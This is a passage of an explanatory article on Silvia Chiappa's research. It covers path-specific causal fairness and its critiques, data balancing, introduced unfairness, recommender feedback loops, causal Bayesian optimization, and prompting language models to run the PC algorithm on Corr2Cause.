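One option is to calculate a range for the fairness measure instead of a single number. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) derived candidate graphs from the data, removed those that contradict what is known about the subject, and sampled possible values of the measure under each remaining graph. They applied the method to COMPAS scores and found a positive spurious effect of being African-American, meaning an association that arises through common causes rather than through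 a path starting at race. Chiappa and Isaac would not count such an association as unfair. But their argument concerned the records of reoffending, while Rho and colleagues studied the scores, so the two results do not contradict each other.

### Can a fair rule leave everyone worse off?

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues questioned whether decisions that satisfy such definitions are desirable. They imagined a college that can admit a fixed share of applicants and knows only their race and test score. Race influences educational opportunities, which influence both the test score and how well prepared an applicant is. The college regards the path from race through opportunities to the test score as unfair, and requires that changing race along this path not change any applicant's chance of admission.

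In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best policy that met this requirement was a lottery in which everyone had the same chance of admission. Under the requirement, the highest chance any applicant has must equal the average chance of the people that applicant might have been in the other group. That average can equal the maximum only if all those people have the maximum chance too. If any test score could have become any other, the same reasoning extends to everyone. Other policies admitted more students from the disadvantaged group and produced more graduates.

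Nilforoshan and colleagues proved two theorems about this. In one, the conditions for the lottery are that there are finitely many kinds of applicant and that a change of group along the unfair paths could turn any kind in one group into any kind in the other. If the college also knows something that the change does not affect, such as age, it can base admissions on that alone.

The other theorem is broader. It states that for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that every decision maker in a certain class prefers some other affordable policy. It has four main conditions:

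- The decision makers agree on who is worth admitting at all and on the ranking within each group, and differ only in how they weigh one group against another.
- Each group contains people worth admitting.
- The fairness rule compares people within a finite number of categories, at least two of which occur in every group.
- An applicant's value to the college in the actual world does not fix what it would be in the counterfactual one. (Formally, the values have a joint density.)

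The result is therefore narrower than "worse for everyone" suggests. It covers people who care about graduates and diversity, but not someone who objects to the unfair treatment itself, whatever the resulting class looks like. It also does not apply when a change of group shifts every score by the same amount, because the college can then set different thresholds for the two groups. This is the case in Chiappa's linear model, where the correction in the example above always adds 2 to M and 1 to L. If ρ is below 1, the shift varies from person to person and the lottery result can apply. The reach of the critique thus depends partly on ρ, which no data can reveal. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect that shifts will usually vary, which seems right for something as complicated as the effect of race on test scores.

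They recommend including the preference for diversity in the college's objective and choosing the policy with the best expected results. Chiappa does not appear to have published a reply. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) addresses the similar problem that counterfactual fairness often forces a policy to ignore everything the sensitive attribute influences. It proposes judging the fairness of the objective instead of the policy.

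### Balancing a dataset

Chiappa has also worked on fairness without path-specific corrections. In *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019), Jiang, Pacchiano, Chiappa and colleagues used optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little change as possible, to give every group the same distribution of scores. *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport* (2020) extended the idea to other notions of fairness and to predicting continuous quantities.

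Her later papers returned to causal graphs. With Jessica Schrouff and others, she studied in 2022 why a medical model that is fair in one setting can be unfair in another, and found that real changes between settings are often more complex than researchers assume. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, with Chiappa as the last author, examined a common remedy. To stop a model from relying on an unwanted factor Z when predicting a label Y, developers often reweight the training data so that the two are independent. Each example gets the weight

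P(Y)·P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

If half the people in a set of photographs are blond and half are men, but only 5% are blond men, each blond man counts 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 5 times.

The team tried this on four tasks with artificial factors and tested the models on data in which Y and Z were unrelated. Three tasks used images of handwritten digits with coloured noise, and one used Amazon reviews with altered words.

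| Task after balancing | Accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour merely associated with the label | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Reviews, where the text influences the label | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits, with a second misleading mark | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits, colour determined jointly by the label and Z | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked well only on the first task, where the unbalanced model had scored 71.7% overall and 38.0% in the worst group. On the reviews, it made the model less dependent on the altered words but reduced its accuracy. A review's text and the hidden cause that links the label to Z both influence whether readers find the review helpful. Selecting examples by their label makes the two correlated, so balancing creates a new link between the useful part of the text and Z, which deleting an arrow from the graph would not do.

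Balancing the data can also change how well other remedies work. A penalty like the one in Chiappa's 2019 method made the review model robust when the team trained it on the original data, but worked less well after balancing. Adding a penalty to balancing helped considerably on the last digit task, but made results worse with the second misleading mark.

When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, balancing raised accuracy in the worst group from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the overall accuracy of 83.9%. Better pre-training narrowed the gap only slightly, and a penalty without balancing cut the worst group's accuracy to 14.6%. Schrouff and colleagues concluded that another, unmeasured factor was probably involved. Their approach does not require a full causal graph, which makes it more practical than the 2019 method, but it identifies a likely kind of failure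 rather than its exact cause.

### Recent use

Researchers continue to build on path-specific fairness. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) applies path-specific effects to treatment decisions based on blood-oxygen readings. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) cites Chiappa's definition and proposes a measure of path-specific harm based on simulated interventions. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025), which concerns predictions that give a set of possible answers, lists her version as future work.

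Tian, He and colleagues (2024), in *SPARC*, criticised existing methods for having been tested only on tables of data, and extended the idea to chest X-rays. They alter each image so that it reveals nothing about the sensitive attribute beyond what the diagnosis already implies, which avoids calculating counterfactuals. They prove that this removes the direct effect and equalises error rates. But the method treats any influence through the recorded diagnosis as fair, so Chiappa and Isaac's objection to the COMPAS measures applies here too. If doctors have underdiagnosed one group, the altered images will preserve that bias.

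## Causal methods in AI safety, experiments and language models

Training on biased diagnoses is what AI safety researchers call a specification problem, in which a system's objective does not match what its designers intend. Chiappa worked on fairness as a safety problem in 2019, when she gave a tutorial at ICML with Jan Leike, then her colleague at DeepMind.

### Fairness as a safety problem

The abstract of the ICML tutorial *Safe Machine Learning* divides safety research into specification, robustness and assurance. Robustness concerns failures on new kinds of data or on inputs designed to mislead a system. Assurance means understanding opaque systems and controlling them while they run. The tutorial concentrated on specification. Chiappa covered fairness, and Leike covered the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a reward.

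The two topics belong together because both involve training a system on a substitute for the real objective, such as past hiring decisions in place of good ones, or a game's score in place of playing the game as intended.

Chiappa was also one of eight organisers of a workshop on safe machine learning at the ICLR conference in May 2019 (ICLR, *SafeML2019*, 2019). The workshop was meant to bring together people working on the safety of present systems and of more advanced future ones. Five of its 35 accepted papers were about long-term safety and two were about fairness (Krakovna, *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, 2019).

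Chiappa sat on a panel about overlaps between areas of safety research with Cynthia Rudin, Catherine Olsson, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (ICLR, *Panel*, 2019). The main conclusion on overlaps was that better interpretability, or understanding of how models reach their outputs, would help with every safety problem. The discussion also included a warning that solutions to present problems might not work for long-term ones. Krakovna does not attribute either point to a speaker, so neither is evidence of Chiappa's views. Chiappa has made no known public statement on long-term risks from AI or on regulation.

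### Unfair predictions from fair labels

Biased training data are a familiar source of unfairness. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, with Chiappa and Tom Everitt as the other authors, studied unfairness that arises in training itself. Their basic measure compares the gap between two groups' average predictions with the gap between their average labels, the recorded outcomes a model learns to predict:

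introduced unfairness = |gap in predictions| − |gap in labels|

Suppose that 80% of male applicants for a job have degrees in maths and 20% in statistics, while the figures for women are reversed. On a hiring test, 51% of the mathematicians and 49% of the statisticians pass, so the pass rate for men is 1.2 percentage points higher than for women. A model that is given only the degree, and is trained to be right as often as possible, will predict a pass for every mathematician and a fail for every statistician. It will therefore predict a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women. That is a gap of 60 points, and training introduced 58.8 of them.

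Changing the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, to squared error solves the problem here. The best predictions are then the probabilities themselves, 0.51 and 0.49, and the gap stays at 1.2 points.

But squared error is not always enough. Ashurst and colleagues showed this by adding numbers to Chiappa and Isaac's example of a music school with a biased entrance test and a fair final exam. Half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. In the final exam, 95% of students with high aptitude and 5% of students with low aptitude pass. In the entrance test, all the men with high aptitude pass, but only 90% of the women with high aptitude do, and 5% of students with low aptitude pass. These assumptions give the following best predictions of the chance of passing the final exam.

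| Student | Model without gender | Model with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Woman who failed the entrance test | 9.5% | 13.6% |
| Man who failed the entrance test | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| Woman who passed the entrance test | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| Man who passed the entrance test | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| Average for women | 48% | 50% |
| Average for men | 52% | 50% |

Men and women pass the final exam equally often, so the four-point gap in the model without gender comes entirely from prediction. Including gender removes the gap, because failing the entrance test is a weaker sign of failing the exam for women than for men. It also lowers the predictions for women who passed the entrance test by 0.2 points. The gap returns if the school converts the probabilities to yes-or-no predictions with a 50% cut-off, because everyone who passed the entrance test is then predicted to pass the exam, and 52.5% of men but 47.5%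 of women passed that test.

The causal graph shows that this can happen only if the best predictor needs an input that is statistically connected to the sensitive attribute. If training uses squared error or a similar loss, the sensitive attribute must also be absent from the inputs and provide information about the label that they do not. Knowing gender adds nothing in the hiring example, because gender affects the test result only through the degree, but it helps in interpreting the music school's entrance test.

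The graph can rule out such an incentive but cannot confirm one, because the incentive also depends on the probabilities. In two sets of 1,000 randomly generated models that met the conditions, the introduced gap exceeded one percentage point in 20% of cases when training counted only right and wrong answers, and in 16% with the better-behaved losses. These results describe the best possible predictors, and real models may perform much worse.

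The paper connects Chiappa's fairness research with Everitt and Carey's work on agents, which uses graphs that show an agent's decision and objective alongside the causes and effects in its environment. Researchers can use such a graph to work out which information would help the agent do better. Ashurst and colleagues treated the prediction as the decision and the training loss as the objective. Their condition on what the sensitive attribute would reveal is the one Everitt, Carey and others derived in 2021 for when extra information can be useful to an agent.

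The paper also identifies a risk in correcting only the unfair paths, as Chiappa had proposed in 2019. Suppose human reviewers give applicants 5 points for a degree in either maths or statistics, then unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. With the same 80–20 split as before, a model that predicts these scores from the degree alone will give mathematicians 5.6 points and statisticians 4.4. The gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points to 0.72, but the model now penalises statistics because more women study it, whereas the reviewers valued the two degrees equally. An auditor who had declared the path through degree fair would miss this. Constraining a model to reduce the influence along an unfair path can even move that influence onto a path considered fair.

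### Feedback loops in recommender systems

Recommender systems can change the interests they predict. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, distinguished the echo chamber, in which repeated exposure to an item strengthens or weakens a user's interest in it, from the filter bubble, in which the system shows only a narrow selection. They simulated a user who sees five of 100 items at a time and whose interest in an item shifts each time they click or ignore it. Interests drifted towards extremes under all five recommendation methods, most slowly when items were chosen at random. Continued random exploration and a steady supply of new items worked best against this drift. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) cites the study as confirming that traditional algorithms tend to create such loops. This overstates the result, because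 the simulation assumed that interests reinforce themselves and involved no real users.

### Choosing the next experiment

*Constrained Causal Bayesian Optimization* (Aglietti, Malek and colleagues, 2023, with Chiappa as last author) presents a method for finding a good intervention in few experiments while keeping other quantities within limits. One example concerns prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that doctors measure to screen for prostate cancer. The aim is to lower PSA by setting a patient's aspirin, statin and calorie intake while keeping average body mass index below 25.

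The method works as follows.

1. Start with a causal graph of the system, which the investigator has to supply, and any existing observations.
2. List the sets of variables worth changing. Aspirin, statins and calories can be combined in seven ways. Average BMI is above 25 without any intervention, and of the three only calorie intake affects it, so the method discards the three combinations without calories and keeps four.
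3. For each remaining combination, build a surrogate model, a cheap statistical stand-in for the real system. It uses Gaussian processes, which give an estimate and its uncertainty for every possible dose or calorie level. There is one for PSA and one for BMI, and the more advanced versions also model how the two vary together.
4. Score the possible interventions and carry out the one with the highest score.
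5. Add the result to the data, update the surrogate model and return to step 4 until the budget runs out. The answer is the best intervention tried that met the constraint.

In the simplest version, which treats PSA and BMI as independent, the score is

expected improvement × probability of meeting the constraint / number of variables changed

Expected improvement is the average amount by which an intervention would beat the best acceptable result so far, counting worse results as zero improvement. Suppose changing calories alone has an expected improvement of 1.0 and a 90% chance of keeping BMI below 25. Its score is 1.0 × 0.9 / 1 = 0.9. If changing all three variables has an expected improvement of 2.4 and the same 90% chance, its score is 2.4 × 0.9 / 3 = 0.72, so the method tries calories alone first. Dividing by the number of variables changed assumes that each change costs the same,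 but an investigator can substitute other costs.

The team tested the method on simulated patients, using published equations for PSA and 20 starting points. With 100 earlier observations, the version that made the fullest use of the causal graph found the best intervention fastest, and every intervention it tried kept average BMI below 25. A standard method without a graph was much slower and broke the limit more often. But with only ten earlier observations, the standard method did better than all the causal ones. Ten observations gave a poor estimate of the causal effects, and the surrogate models understated the uncertainty in that estimate, so the causal methods explored too little.

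Knowing the graph helped little in a simulation of signalling proteins in immune cells, where the standard method did about as well. It helped more in two invented systems, where the standard method reached a worse solution because it sets every available variable at once, which blocks effects that would otherwise pass from one variable to another.

If the graph is wrong, the method may discard the best combination at the second step. *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies scaling as the method's main limitation because the work grows with the number of constraints and candidate combinations. Discarding combinations helps most when the graph has few arrows.

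Chiappa and her colleagues have relaxed some of these assumptions in other papers. In 2023, Malek, Aglietti and Chiappa studied how to choose interventions when the graph is unknown. They treated this as a bandit problem, in which one repeatedly chooses among actions whose average payoffs are uncertain, and made it manageable by assuming that the effects of different variables on the outcome add up. Gultchin, Aglietti, Bellot and Chiappa allowed an intervention to be a rule, such as a dose that depends on a patient's age, instead of one fixed value for everyone.

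### A language model that writes the scoring rule

Expected improvement is only one rule for choosing the next experiment, and the best rule varies from problem to problem. *FunBO* (Aglietti, Ktena and colleagues, 2024), again with Chiappa as last author, uses a language model to write new rules. It does not use a causal graph. It builds on FunSearch, an earlier method in which a language model proposes programs and a separate evaluator scores them.

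The search starts with the code for expected improvement. In each round, the language model receives two earlier rules, with the better one last, and is asked to write an improved version. The evaluator runs a complete optimisation with the new rule on a set of practice functions. It gives higher scores to rules that get close to the true minimum and do so in few trials, so the minima of the practice functions must be known. Good rules go into a database that the next round draws from.

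The new rules did better than standard general-purpose ones, including on kinds of function absent from the practice set, and were competitive with rules tailored to one kind of function. They are also short pieces of code that people can read, unlike the neural networks that some earlier methods produced.

### Leading a language model through the PC algorithm

Chiappa's other work with language models concerns how well they reason about causes. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) tested language models on Corr2Cause, a benchmark of logical puzzles, in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*. Each puzzle lists the correlations and independences among two to six variables, followed by a causal claim. The claim is valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the description. The variables have names such as A and B, so a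 model cannot answer from what it has read about the subject.

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is an existing statistical procedure for such problems. The team divided it into seven subquestions and added an eighth for the final answer. For example, A and B might each be correlated with C but independent of each other, and the claim might be that A directly causes C.

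| Subquestion | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Connect every pair of variables | A–B, A–C, B–C |
| 2 | Remove the line between any two variables that are independent, with or without holding others fixed | A–C, B–C |
| 3–6 | Find unconnected pairs with a common neighbour, and point both lines at the neighbour unless holding it fixed makes the pair independent | A → C ← B |
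| 7 | Add any arrows needed to avoid creating further patterns of this kind | No change |
| 8 | Compare the claim with the graph | Valid |

The arrows must point at C because A and B would be correlated if C caused both of them or lay on a causal chain between them. If A and B were instead correlated and became independent only when C was held fixed, the data would fit a chain in either direction (A → C → B or B → C → A) or a common cause (A ← C → B). The two lines would then stay without arrows, and the claim would be invalid because it is false in some of these graphs.

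The model receives one subquestion at a time, with worked examples and only the earlier answers it needs. The subquestions and examples are the same for every puzzle. The team tested Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Ultra 1.0, PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on 2,246 puzzles, but ran GPT-4 Turbo on only a fifth of them because of the cost.

Only 15.23% of the claims are valid, so a program that always answered "invalid" would be right almost 85% of the time. The main measure was therefore the F1 score, which combines the share of valid claims a model finds with the share of its "valid" answers that are correct. It runs from 0 to 1, and always answering "invalid" scores 0. The new method had the highest F1 score with all five models. With PaLM 2, it scored 0.64, compared with 0.30 for ordinary worked examples with reasoning.

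PaLM 2's accuracy with the method was 88.7%, less than four points better than always answering "invalid". Its accuracy and F1 score together imply that it found about two thirds of the valid claims and that almost four in ten of its "valid" answers were wrong. It was nearly always right with up to four variables but did worse with five or six. In one error the team traced, the model found the correct graph but then misread a line without an arrow as having one. The team did not measure how often the earlier steps went wrong, because the benchmark supplies only final answers.

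The method seems to depend little on wording. Renaming the variables in the subquestions and examples did not lower PaLM 2's score, and paraphrasing them lowered it only slightly. The method also worked on two puzzles written as everyday stories, but two are too few to show much. It needs 16 calls to the language model per puzzle, whereas a conventional program can run the PC algorithm once someone has translated the puzzle into its input. Sgouritsa and colleagues acknowledged this alternative but argued that models should have some reasoning skills of their own because tools may not always be available.

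These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) lists one model at 92.0 out of 100 on Corr2Cause, compared with 29.1 for GPT-4 without special prompting. Both are averages over six types of causal relation on a larger test set, so they are not directly comparable with PaLM 2's 0.64. The paper also introduces 18,000 harder puzzles with causal graphs 7 to 24 levels deep, compared with at most six levels in the original puzzles.

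### BIG-Bench Extra Hard and later tests

Chiappa was also one of many co-authors of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a 2025 test of general reasoning led by Mehran Kazemi. It has 23 tasks, including causal understanding, spatial reasoning and humour, and replaced an earlier test on which the best models had scored almost perfectly. Her individual contribution is unknown.

The best models initially averaged between 9.8% and 44.8%, depending on their type. Google's Gemma 4 31B now leads LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* leaderboard with 74.4%. The leaderboard covers few models, and the strongest models of late 2026 probably score higher.

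No 2026 paper by Chiappa has been found, but other researchers still use the benchmarks she worked with. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) uses Corr2Cause and BIG-Bench Extra Hard to test causal reasoning on problems unlike those in training. *CausalDS* (2026) tests a more practical skill, how well AI agents reason about causes when they analyse data, and the models it tests include GPT-6.
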